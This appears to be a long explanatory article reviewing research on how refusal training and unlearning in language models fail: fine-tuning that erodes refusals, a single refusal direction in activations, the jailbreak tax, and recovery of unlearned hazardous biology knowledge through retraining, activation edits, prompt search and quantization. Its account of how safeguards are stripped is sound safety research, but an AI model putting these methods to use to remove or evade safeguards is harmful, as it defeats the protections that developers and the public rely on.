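The reason harmless training weakens refusal is less obvious. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its refusal training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may work against its harmlessness. The effect depends on the model and the data. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, but training it on grade-school mathematics raised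 the rate only to 3.3%. Google's Gemma-1.1-7B started at 1.8% and stayed below 3% after fine-tuning on each harmless dataset they tried.

These models are now old, and newer models may not have the same rates. The weakness itself seems to have persisted, at least in models whose weights are public. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares 21 such models under nine kinds of tampering, takes it as established that changing a model's weights can undermine its safeguards. It tests harmless fine-tuning as well as deliberate attacks.

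### Three explanations

#### The first few words

Refusals tend to begin the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a set of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes these opening words and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was.

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

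P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.6 and finishes an answer it has started with probability 0.9. It then gives the harmful answer 54% of the time. Training that lowers the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged reduces this to 0.09%. The model now looks safe, but if something caused it to start a harmful answer, it would still finish 90% of the time.

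Qi and colleagues compared models before and after safety training, token by token, along the text of harmful answers. The two versions' token probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. Models without safety training were also much less likely to produce harmful answers when the experimenters supplied a refusal as the opening. Starting the answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7B without safety training from 68.6% to 2.1%. The safety-trained version produced harmful text 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first forty.

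They also explain why training would have this effect. People who write example answers don't start to comply and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises the later parts of such answers. The same limit stopped reinforcement learning from unlocking some password-locked models.

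#### One direction in the activations

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They compared the residual stream on harmful and harmless requests, much as Le and colleagues later compared it with and without a password. In each model they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

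Erasing the direction worked less well in some models. In Llama-2-7B, it led to harmful answers on 79.9% of test requests, but on only 22.6% when the prompt included the model's standard safety instructions. For the 70-billion-weight version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Arditi and colleagues also say they don't know what the direction represents. It might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

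#### Toxic features left in place

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai et al., 2024) studied toxic language, such as insults and obscenities, in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Some of the model's neurons make toxic words more likely when active. Training the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

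The neurons that promoted toxic words had barely changed. Many tiny changes elsewhere in the network had shifted the residual stream so that it activated these neurons less. The wrapper that Jain and colleagues found, by contrast, was a local change. When Lee and colleagues made just seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate, the score returned to 0.458. They conclude that the training had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text rather than removed it.

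### Evidence that separates the explanations

More than one of these explanations could be right, because they concern different things (the words of the answer, the activations and the weights). Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction from activations at the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer. If processing at those tokens determines whether the model refuses, erasing the direction would also change the first words of its answer.

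In 2024, Qi and colleagues ran the best test of how much the opening of a response matters. They fine-tuned models on 100 harmful examples while limiting how much the probabilities of the first five tokens could change. Llama-2's harmfulness rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, and Gemma's ended at 1.9%, compared with 81.6%. Changes to the opening therefore account for much of fine-tuning's effect on refusal.

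Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2 to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. When given forty tokens of such an answer, the model then produced harmful text 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still weaken its refusals, though sometimes by less than before. This suggests that refusals are fragile only partly because refusal training mainly affects the first few words of an answer.

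Later work suggests that the shallowness comes from the usual training methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training three models in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO did, raising average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens from 3.3 to 9.0. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that activations still distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones deep into the text, and do so more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is strongest when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and much weaker at the words of the answer. A model can therefore continue a harmful text even when its activations distinguish that text from a harmless one.

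The claim that a single direction controls refusal now looks too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were unsafe, unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, though the safety-related ones were closer to one another. Pushing a model along any of them changed its rates of correct and mistaken refusal in much the same way. The paper proposes that all kinds of refusal share a core, with additional features for each kind. *Minionese* (2026) describes two related findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. In the second study, a model could still represent a request as harmful after its refusal had been suppressed.

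Lee and colleagues' explanation has needed the most correction, and Andrew Lee helped to correct it. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on four models, including GPT-2 medium. Turning down the 256 most toxic neurons to their levels after DPO produced only 24% of the full reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, and as little as 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons of this type, roughly half of which pushed toward toxicity. The weights again hardly changed, so the finding that training leaves the toxic features in place still holds, but training doesn't work mainly by quieting a few of them. Neither study looked at refusal, and a model could decline requests in a different way from how it avoids obscenities.

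### Compliance and competence

Suppose a model answered 80% of questions correctly before refusal training. After someone weakens its refusals, it might answer 95% of the questions but get only 40% of those answers right, or answer 40% and get 80% of those right. The overall shares of correct answers are similar, at 38% and 32%. But in the first case the model's answers have become less accurate, while in the second its capability is intact and it just refuses more often. A report that gives only the compliance rate would make the model look far more capable in the first case.

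Arditi and colleagues ran their edited models on standard tests. In the largest model from each of five families, erasing the direction changed scores on general knowledge, school science and grade-school mathematics by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. They point out that some TruthfulQA questions, on subjects such as conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to what models refuse. These tests show that the edit did little general damage. But the models already answered most of these questions before the edit, so the scores don't measure how good the answers are on subjects they used to refuse.

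Capabilities that remain after refusal training are difficult to measure because harmful answers are hard to grade and outsiders rarely have a version of the model without refusal training to compare with. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore made models refuse mathematics and biology questions with known answers, then tested eight ways of getting past the refusal. Llama-3.1-70B solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems before it was fine-tuned to refuse mathematics, and declined 95.5% of them afterwards.

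They count only the questions that the model answers, and define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is missing:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy on answered questions) / original accuracy

In the example above, the first model has a tax of 50% and the second a tax of zero. The formula can understate the tax if a model answers the easy questions and keeps refusing the hard ones.

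Some methods of bypassing the refusal preserved almost all of the model's accuracy. When the refusal came from an instruction in the prompt, a second instruction that cancelled it restored full accuracy. Fine-tuning the model to answer again also largely preserved its accuracy. Other methods, especially those that reworded the request, got the model to answer but reduced its accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. In one example, the correct answer was 20 kilograms, but the model gave a detailed explanation that concluded the answer was 7. There was no clear relation between how often a method worked and how much it reduced accuracy. The loss was not reliably smaller for larger models or greater on harder problems.

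Other methods recovered the skill, so refusal training did not destroy it, and the low scores are a lower limit on what the model can do. An evaluator who got past a model's refusals with a method that also made its answers worse could wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

The fine-tuning examples probably did not reteach the skill, since the model could solve nearly all the problems before it learned to refuse them, and it did about as well on other subjects after refusal training as before. A more serious limitation is that the refusals were artificial and recent, so they may have been easier to undo cleanly than the refusals that developers train into a product. Nikolić and colleagues partly addressed this by rewording mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them on its own. Some methods then got answers in over 99% of cases,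 with accuracy up to 26% lower than on similar problems about unicorns and potions. The team suggests that developers give researchers access to versions without safety training, to allow the same comparison on tasks that are actually harmful.

### Refusal that survives fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers controls the training and can take steps to preserve refusal. In the 2023 study, Qi and colleagues added 100 examples of refusals to the 100 harmful ones. This lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Adding refusals to the Alpaca data helped less, lowering the rate from 31.8% to about 20%. Constraining changes to the first five tokens, as in the 2024 study, worked better and usually reduced task performance only slightly. Llama-2 learned to summarise conversations almost as well as with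 ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy in grade-school mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

Neither measure restricts someone who has the weights and can train the model however they like, so a safeguard against them has to be part of the model itself. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) tested a method for making safeguards against hazardous knowledge resist such training, using 26 fine-tuning set-ups for biosecurity and 24 each for chemical security and cybersecurity. Most of the set-ups removed ordinary safeguards. The new method did better, but its success varied with the kind of fine-tuning and with which attacks the developers had simulated during training.

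*TamperBench* cites an assessment that developers of defences against fine-tuning often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning updates, while independent testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. Part of the gap probably arises because developers test their defences against attacks like the ones they had in mind when they built them. *TamperBench* attempts to put defences from different groups through the same tests.

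Several hundred updates is still many more than the five that Llama-2 needed in the ten-example experiment of 2023, so these defences may well make a safeguard harder to remove. But a model whose refusals resist fine-tuning can still retain the full capability, as the models with circuit-broken locks did. Some developers therefore use unlearning to try to remove the knowledge itself.

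## Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model without affecting anything else. Researchers first took it up because of privacy laws, and most early methods were designed to erase particular records or facts. Ideally, the result is indistinguishable from a model trained from the start without the unwanted material.

Unlearning has a more ambitious aim than refusal training. If unlearning works, an attacker gains nothing by getting past a refusal, and retraining the model should take about as long as teaching the subject to a model that never knew it.

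### The WMDP questions and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of test questions and an unlearning method that much of the research uses. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Publishing the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to those facts or is closely related to them. The team held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive. A model scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones.

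The unlearning method is called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It needs some text to forget, such as biology papers related to the questions, and some text to retain, for which Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles. Training then reduces a loss with two parts:

loss = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over the forget text + α × average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over the retain text

Here h_new is the vector of activations at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and h_old is the corresponding vector in an untouched copy. The direction u is a unit vector, chosen at random and then kept fixed. c sets how far the activations should move along u, and α sets the weight of the second term.

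Suppose the list had only two numbers, with u equal to (0.6, 0.8) and c equal to 100. A word in a paper about viruses might start with activations of (3, 1), and a word in an article about football with (2, 5). The first part of the loss pulls the virus word toward (60, 80), and the second penalises any movement of the football word away from (2, 5). Other words in the virus paper also move toward (60, 80), so the later layers receive much the same large, meaningless signal whatever the paper was about.

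RMU lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell by only one point, to 57.1%. However, it also lost much of its knowledge of two neighbouring subjects, introductory virology and computer security.

Li and colleagues tested whether the knowledge could still be recovered. Linear probes on the activations did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also ran an automated search for text that would make a model answer a hazardous question. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original Yi-34B and failed after 2,500 steps on the unlearned version, though they tried only two questions. They acknowledged that RMU may obscure the knowledge more than remove it, because it changes the weights of only three layers.

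### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Training an RMU model on the whole forget text brings its score back up. This proves little, because that text is about the very subject of the test and could simply teach it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way around the problem. (Roger is the same researcher who proposed password-locked models.)

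Researchers can test whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They choose facts so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others. They make the model unlearn all the facts, retrain it on some of them, and test it on the rest. If the knowledge is gone, retraining can restore only the facts it includes, and the model has to guess the others. If unlearning only hid all the facts in the same way, retraining on some of them may undo the hiding and bring back the other facts too.

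For example, suppose a model knows the years of ten events, and unlearning reduces its accuracy on them to chance. The tester retrains it on eight of them, including the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975), then asks about one of the other two, the release of Pac-Man, with four years to choose from. The model can't infer the correct answer, 1980, from the date Juan Carlos became king. One right answer could be luck, but a model that does well on hundreds of such questions must have kept the dates in its weights.

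Deeb and Roger used 785 facts per dataset, split into five groups of 157. They retrained each model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with a different test group. Three datasets held facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions. They discarded about three quarters of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions to remove overlapping ones. The fourth dataset paired invented names with random birthdays, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning.

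They tested RMU and two other methods. Gradient difference trains the model to make the forget text less probable and the retain text more probable. The third method trains the model on the wrong answers to each question. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each so that accuracy on material the model should keep fell by no more than 5%. They measured success by a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts after retraining / accuracy of the original model on them after the same retraining

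| Unlearning method | Recovery rate, facts from pretraining | Recovery rate, invented birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | over 88% | high |
| Gradient difference | over 88% | under 35% |
| Training on wrong answers | over 88% | under 35% |

This rate counts lucky guesses, unlike the recovery fraction used for password-locked models. If the original model scored 70%, a model that knew nothing and scored 25% by guessing would have a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would then mean that about 81% of the original model's accuracy above guessing had come back.

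Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep had fallen to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the held-out years. So limiting damage to the rest of the model wasn't the only reason the knowledge survived.

### The birthdays that stayed forgotten

An early version of the birthday dataset listed some names twice with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the forgotten dates. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger fixed the error, and most of the recovery after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers disappeared. They also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best accuracy on the held-out ones was 31.2%. So after retraining, models unlearned with the two methods that had recovery rates under 35% did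 not do much better than a model that had never learned the dates.

A second experiment shows that the test can detect hidden birthdays. Deeb and Roger trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half. The unlearning could not remove the dates because the weights that held them were frozen. Accuracy on the birthdays targeted for unlearning fell to 32%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 92%.

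It isn't clear why facts from pretraining come back and these birthdays don't. In the comments on Roger's post about the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, one reader suggested that random dates follow no pattern, so the model memorises each one separately and can lose it separately. Roger found this plausible but pointed out that the years of events seem just as separate, and they did come back. He thought evidence had grown for another explanation, that fine-tuning makes shallow changes which further training easily reverses. This would fit the small digit models described earlier, where locks added by fine-tuning were easier to remove than locks learned from the start. Whatever the reason, a benchmark that teaches a model invented facts and then measures how well it forgets them may make unlearning look better than it is.

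The test can also miss knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some facts would leave the others hidden, and they would seem to have been removed. Roger raised a worse possibility in the same discussion. If developers found a way to make fine-tuning fail, a model could answer questions about a subject only when given a password, and his test would not detect that knowledge. The circuit-broken password locks described earlier come close to this case.

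The design also does not extend easily from facts to skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, which is hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

### Recovery from unrelated text

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, ruled out reteaching in a different way, either by using training data unrelated to the forgotten subject or by leaving the weights unchanged. They studied the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B and two versions they trained themselves. One used negative preference optimisation (NPO), a general unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less likely. The other used DPO to refuse the hazardous questions, as a comparison with ordinary safety training.

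The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%. The ten training examples came from general biology text that excluded the hazardous material.

| Training | Before recovery | After fine-tuning on ten examples | After an edit to the activations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| DPO (refusal) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% |

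Ten passages of general biology can't contain the answers to more than a thousand specialised questions, yet they closed 92% of the gap for RMU. The edit to the activations is even clearer evidence that the unlearned model still had the knowledge. It removes one direction per layer, much as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal, and leaves the weights unchanged. Łucki and colleagues found the directions by comparing the unlearned model with the original, so they used some outside information. But the same few directions are used for every question, so, like the reference graft, they contain no information about which answer is right.

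By this measure RMU removed less than refusal training did. NPO held up best, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. But it also lowered the MMLU score more, from 58.1% to 52.1%, and fine-tuning on a thousand unrelated examples undid it completely.

A prompt could also recover some of the knowledge. An improved version of the automated search that had failed in Li and colleagues' tests found opening text that raised the RMU model's score to 53.9%. The search used only six of the questions, so the text can't have supplied the answers to the rest. The model therefore still possessed much of the capability, in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense.

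The multiple-choice scores overstate what an attacker would gain from this. With such text in front of the question, the model could talk normally again, but its written answers were often wrong and overconfident. The text that restored the highest scores didn't always restore normal conversation.

### Related text and rounded weights

Someone trying to recover material that a model has unlearned may fine-tune it on text that is related to the material but doesn't contain it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) call this benign relearning in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. The attacker needs the model's weights or a service for fine-tuning it, and aims to get answers that the unlearned model wouldn't give by itself.

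Their explanation is that the original training linked pieces of knowledge together. In a simplified experiment, they varied how often two keywords occurred together in the data, then retrained the unlearned model on only one of them. The more often the two had occurred together, the easier it was to recover the other. If the second keyword returns without appearing in the retraining text, the model can't have relearned it from that text and must have kept the link. This is harder to establish with ordinary related text. An article about a novel might name a character or give away part of the plot, so each example would need to be checked for what it reveals.

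Unlearned knowledge can return without further training. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, took unlearned models and quantized them, which means storing their weights at lower precision, as people often do to save memory. With 8 bits per weight, which allows 256 values, the models behaved much as they had at full precision. With 4 bits, which allows only 16, they tended to recover the forgotten knowledge.

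For example, suppose the permitted values are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.43 to 0.45. With 16 values, both numbers round to 0.467, and the change is lost. With 256, they round to 0.427 and 0.451, so most of the change survives. Researchers who want unlearning to leave the rest of the model intact have a reason to keep changes this small.

Rounding rules out reteaching more completely than any of the fine-tuning experiments, since it uses no text or answers. It also doesn't improve models in general, since the original model's score on a measure of general performance fell from 55.2 to 48.2 after rounding to 4 bits. So when rounding makes an unlearned model better at the forgotten subject, it probably does so by erasing the unlearning. An unlearning method that moved the weights much further might survive rounding, but that would show only that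 the change to the weights was large.

### Eight methods compared

These results might reflect a poor choice of unlearning methods. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the same biology questions. They then tried to recover the knowledge in eleven ways, five through the prompt and six by changing the weights or activations. The table gives the highest accuracy from each kind of attempt, and a score out of 10 for how well the unlearned model held a conversation.

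| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt | Best change to weights or activations | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
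| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tampering attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Prompts recovered little of the lost accuracy, while changes inside the model recovered most of it in seven of the eight cases. Fine-tuning undid the unlearning in 16 steps or fewer. Erasure of language memory had the lowest score after unlearning, but it was also the method whose lost knowledge came back completely, so a low score evidently doesn't indicate how much of the knowledge is gone.

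Recovered scores stayed low only for tampering attack resistance, where the best was 36%, and that model could barely hold a conversation. It may have failed the biology test just because it could no longer write fluently, so the result doesn't show that the method removed biology knowledge in particular.

Representation rerouting is the method behind circuit-breaking, which had protected Le and colleagues' password lock from ordinary fine-tuning. In this experiment, the best attack raised accuracy from 26% to 66%, recovering 91% of the lost accuracy. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different models, training and attacks, but they show that how well circuit-breaking resists recovery depends on how it is applied and which attacks are used to test it.

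Che and colleagues' fine-tuning results are weaker evidence of storage than Deeb and Roger's, because some of Che and colleagues' runs trained on biology papers from the forget text, which could have retaught some answers. The best attack raised the original model's score by only one point, but this doesn't rule out reteaching, because that model already knew most of what the papers could teach it. Runs on Wikipedia text avoid this problem, and their success varied across the models more like that of some prompt attacks than that of training on biology papers. Part of the recovery in the table may therefore be reteaching.

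### Newer methods

*TamperBench* counts dozens of defences against tampering proposed in the past several years. Some aim to make the knowledge harder to bring back, and these have done poorly in independent tests. Representation noising, for example, tries to scramble a model's internal representation of harmful material so that fine-tuning can't use it. Deeb and Roger tested a model supplied by the method's developers, tried a wider range of training settings, and recovered as much as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Roger also reports that tampering attack resistance fails against LoRA, which most people use to fine-tune open models. Che and colleagues included LoRA among their attacks and still got no more than 36%, perhaps because so little of the model was left to recover.

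*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) offers an explanation for Deeb and Roger's results. It hypothesizes that current methods add a single inhibitor, a mechanism that blocks the knowledge in certain contexts. Retraining on a few facts would remove the inhibitor and so bring back all the facts together. The paper draws on defence in depth, in which several imperfect barriers each block some of what the others miss. Several inhibitors might well be harder to remove than one, but they would still block the knowledge rather than erase it, so a model with enough of them could pass the split-facts test with all its knowledge in place.

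*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes a different criticism of RMU, that it disturbs activations without regard to which features carry the hazardous knowledge. A more selective version that disturbs chosen features could reduce the damage to subjects like virology. But it still works by disturbing activations, and choosing them more precisely doesn't imply that the weights behind them have lost any of the hazardous knowledge.

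Researchers define unlearning differently. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues treat it as a special case of editing a model's knowledge, in which the new answer is a refusal or an empty response. By that definition, a model can unlearn a fact and still store it. According to *K-Bench* (2026), which compares thirteen methods, those that change the weights rely on the assumption that a model's answers to a set of test questions are enough to show what it still knows. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and filter the model's input or reasoning, or edit its activations, while it runs. *K-Bench* says these preserve general ability but warns that they may suppress the answers and leave the knowledge intact.

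### Does the knowledge have to be gone?

Li and colleagues never promised that RMU would survive retraining. They had in mind a company that keeps its weights private, so that users can only send text and read the reply. Such a company can let customers fine-tune the model and then apply unlearning afterwards, just before putting it into service. On this view, most of the experiments above give the attacker a power that the method was never meant to resist. (For models with public weights, they say plainly that unlearning doesn't deal with relearning.)

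Deeb and Roger accept part of this, writing that safety does not strictly require removing information, since making it hard enough to access may suffice. Che and colleagues' prompt-attack results give the defence some support. The best of five attacks raised RMU's score by 8 points and representation rerouting's by 2.

It is hard to know how thorough a search for prompts must be before concluding that none will recover the unlearned knowledge. RMU's developers searched for a prompt that would break it and found none, but a modified search succeeded within the year. The modified search needed access to the weights, which a company's customers wouldn't have, but customers could use any prompt found that way. Fine-tuning gives a more cautious estimate of what can be recovered. In Che and colleagues' tests, it nearly always recovered more than the best prompt did, and models vulnerable to one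 tended to be vulnerable to the other. A model whose weights are private isn't necessarily unsafe if it fails a fine-tuning test, but the company is then relying on nobody finding a prompt that works.

One reader of Roger's post objected that the test might be too strict even as a test of removal. If everything about Harry Potter were cut precisely out of a model, the cut might leave a gap in the shape of the missing knowledge, and a little retraining could restore that knowledge even though it had really been removed. Roger replied that a gap so easy to fill offers little safety, since an attacker could fill it too, and perhaps so could a model with aims of its own.

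That answers the worry about safety, but the objection still bears on whether the knowledge was stored. The objection is stronger for some subjects than for others. With a novel, a few facts could help a model work out others, because the surrounding knowledge may narrow down what is missing. But a model could not work out the year Pac-Man came out from what it knows about other events. For connected subjects like biology, it would help to test how quickly the same retraining works on a model that never learned the material, such as one whose developers filtered it out of the training data.

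## Comparison with models that never learned the material

Fast relearning is evidence of storage only if a matched model that never learned the subject is slower with the same training. Borrowing the psychologists' term, we can express the head start as savings:

savings = 1 − (steps to recover / steps to learn afresh)

A step is one update of the weights. Both models train on the same data, with the same settings, until they reach the same score. In an invented example, an unlearned model regains 60% accuracy after 50 steps, and a model that never learned the subject reaches it after 1,000. The savings are 1 − 50/1,000, or 0.95. Savings of 0 would mean no head start, and negative savings would mean the unlearned model was slower.

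We can calculate savings from Jain and colleagues' experiments. They were about 0.99 for two of the story-writing models, which needed 30 updates, against about 3,000 for models that had never learned the skill. Savings were only 0.33 for the letter-counting models (about 3,000 updates against 4,500), though this figure is probably too low because the control used a higher learning rate. The letter-counting models still had the skill, so low savings don't show that a capability is gone.

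Most of the unlearning studies described above compare the retrained model only with the original one. This measures how much of the material the model recovered, but not how quickly a model that had never learned it would do so. Including such a model is expensive because it has to be pretrained from scratch.

### Filtering the pretraining data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with and without the material. All the models had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights, and were trained on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers removed documents related to the hazardous biology that the WMDP benchmark covers, then repeated some of the remaining text to reach the same total.

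The filter has up to two steps. A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software searches every pretraining document for these terms and keeps those that contain fewer than two, over 90% of the total. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it rates as hazardous. For example, a news story that mentions a pathogen and a vaccine might go to the classifier, which should keep it. The stronger version of the filter doesn't use the classifier and removes every document with two or more of the terms, which is 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weaker version uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removes 5.0%.

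Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter tests. One drops the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other doesn't show the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer. On the second test, the models trained on filtered data scored at chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

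The team then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the hazardous-biology documents, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, and the paper reports that they did so more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. That would roughly correspond to savings above 0.9 for the knowledge those safeguards hide, but the estimate is imprecise because "resisted" isn't a fixed score.

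In another experiment, which is easier to interpret, they fine-tuned the models in the same way on Wikipedia articles instead. Models protected by circuit-breaking, one of the unlearning methods in Che and colleagues' comparison, quickly regained the hazardous biology knowledge, while the filtered models didn't improve at all. So the articles hadn't taught the subject, and the circuit-broken models must have already stored it. Łucki and colleagues had argued the same from the content of their ten biology passages, but this experiment confirms it with a control.

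The filtered models also show that a multiple-choice score can rise without any knowledge coming back. Attacks on the activations raised these models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but did not work on the test without options. O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on hazardous documents that a language model had rewritten with false information. This often raised their scores, although false documents shouldn't teach correct answers. The team suspects that the models had gained enough general familiarity with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions. Some of the recovery that other studies measured with ordinary WMDP questions may have the same cause, but it is hard to know how much without a filtered model for comparison.

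A filtered model can still use facts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the models don't possess this capability, because the prompt supplies the answer, but the distinction would matter little if a model could search the web. Adding circuit-breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstract. None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract.

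Filtering training data may work only for certain capabilities. Models trained on text without toxic or otherwise harmful material did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than ordinary ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. If they are right, it is much easier to train a model that never learns virology than one that never learns to insult people.

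### Same outputs, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used a filtered model as a target for unlearning. (This is not the Lee of the toxicity study.) They trained a small model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone. They call the English-only model the oracle because it behaves as the bilingual model should after perfect unlearning of Korean. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to match the oracle's token probabilities on text in both languages.

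The loss for this training is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

divergence = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the oracle's probability for a token and q is the other model's. If the oracle gives the only two possible tokens 80% and 20%, and the other model gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.28 bits. The divergence is zero when both models assign the same probabilities, and it was close to zero by the end of training.

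Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, which started from random weights, to match the oracle in the same way. They then trained all three on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle, while the model started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's speed. The same happened with arithmetic, with addition and subtraction as the skills to keep and multiplication and division as the ones to forget.

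This comparison is a strong control for research on unlearning. The three models had the same design and nearly the same outputs, and they received the same retraining, so the head start must have come from what earlier training had left in the weights. The bilingual model had trained on twice as much text as the oracle, which could have made it quicker to learn any new language. The arithmetic version controlled for this by training the oracle for just as many steps, with extra English text in place of the multiplication and division, and the result was the same.

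Even an unlearned model that behaves perfectly may therefore still store the knowledge.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the token probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers often distil a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. Lee and colleagues realised that distillation could also remove capabilities that unlearning only hides.

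A student with random weights starts with no knowledge of Korean and learns only from the teacher's outputs. If the teacher has unlearned Korean, its outputs on Korean text might spread the probability almost evenly over all tokens, and the student would learn nothing about the language from them. The teacher's weights may still store Korean, but the student never receives them. Fine-tuning the original model starts from weights that store Korean and only needs to change them enough to alter the outputs.

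The team tested this with three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and maximising entropy, which trains the model to spread its probabilities evenly on the unwanted material. With each method, the student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and some students were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

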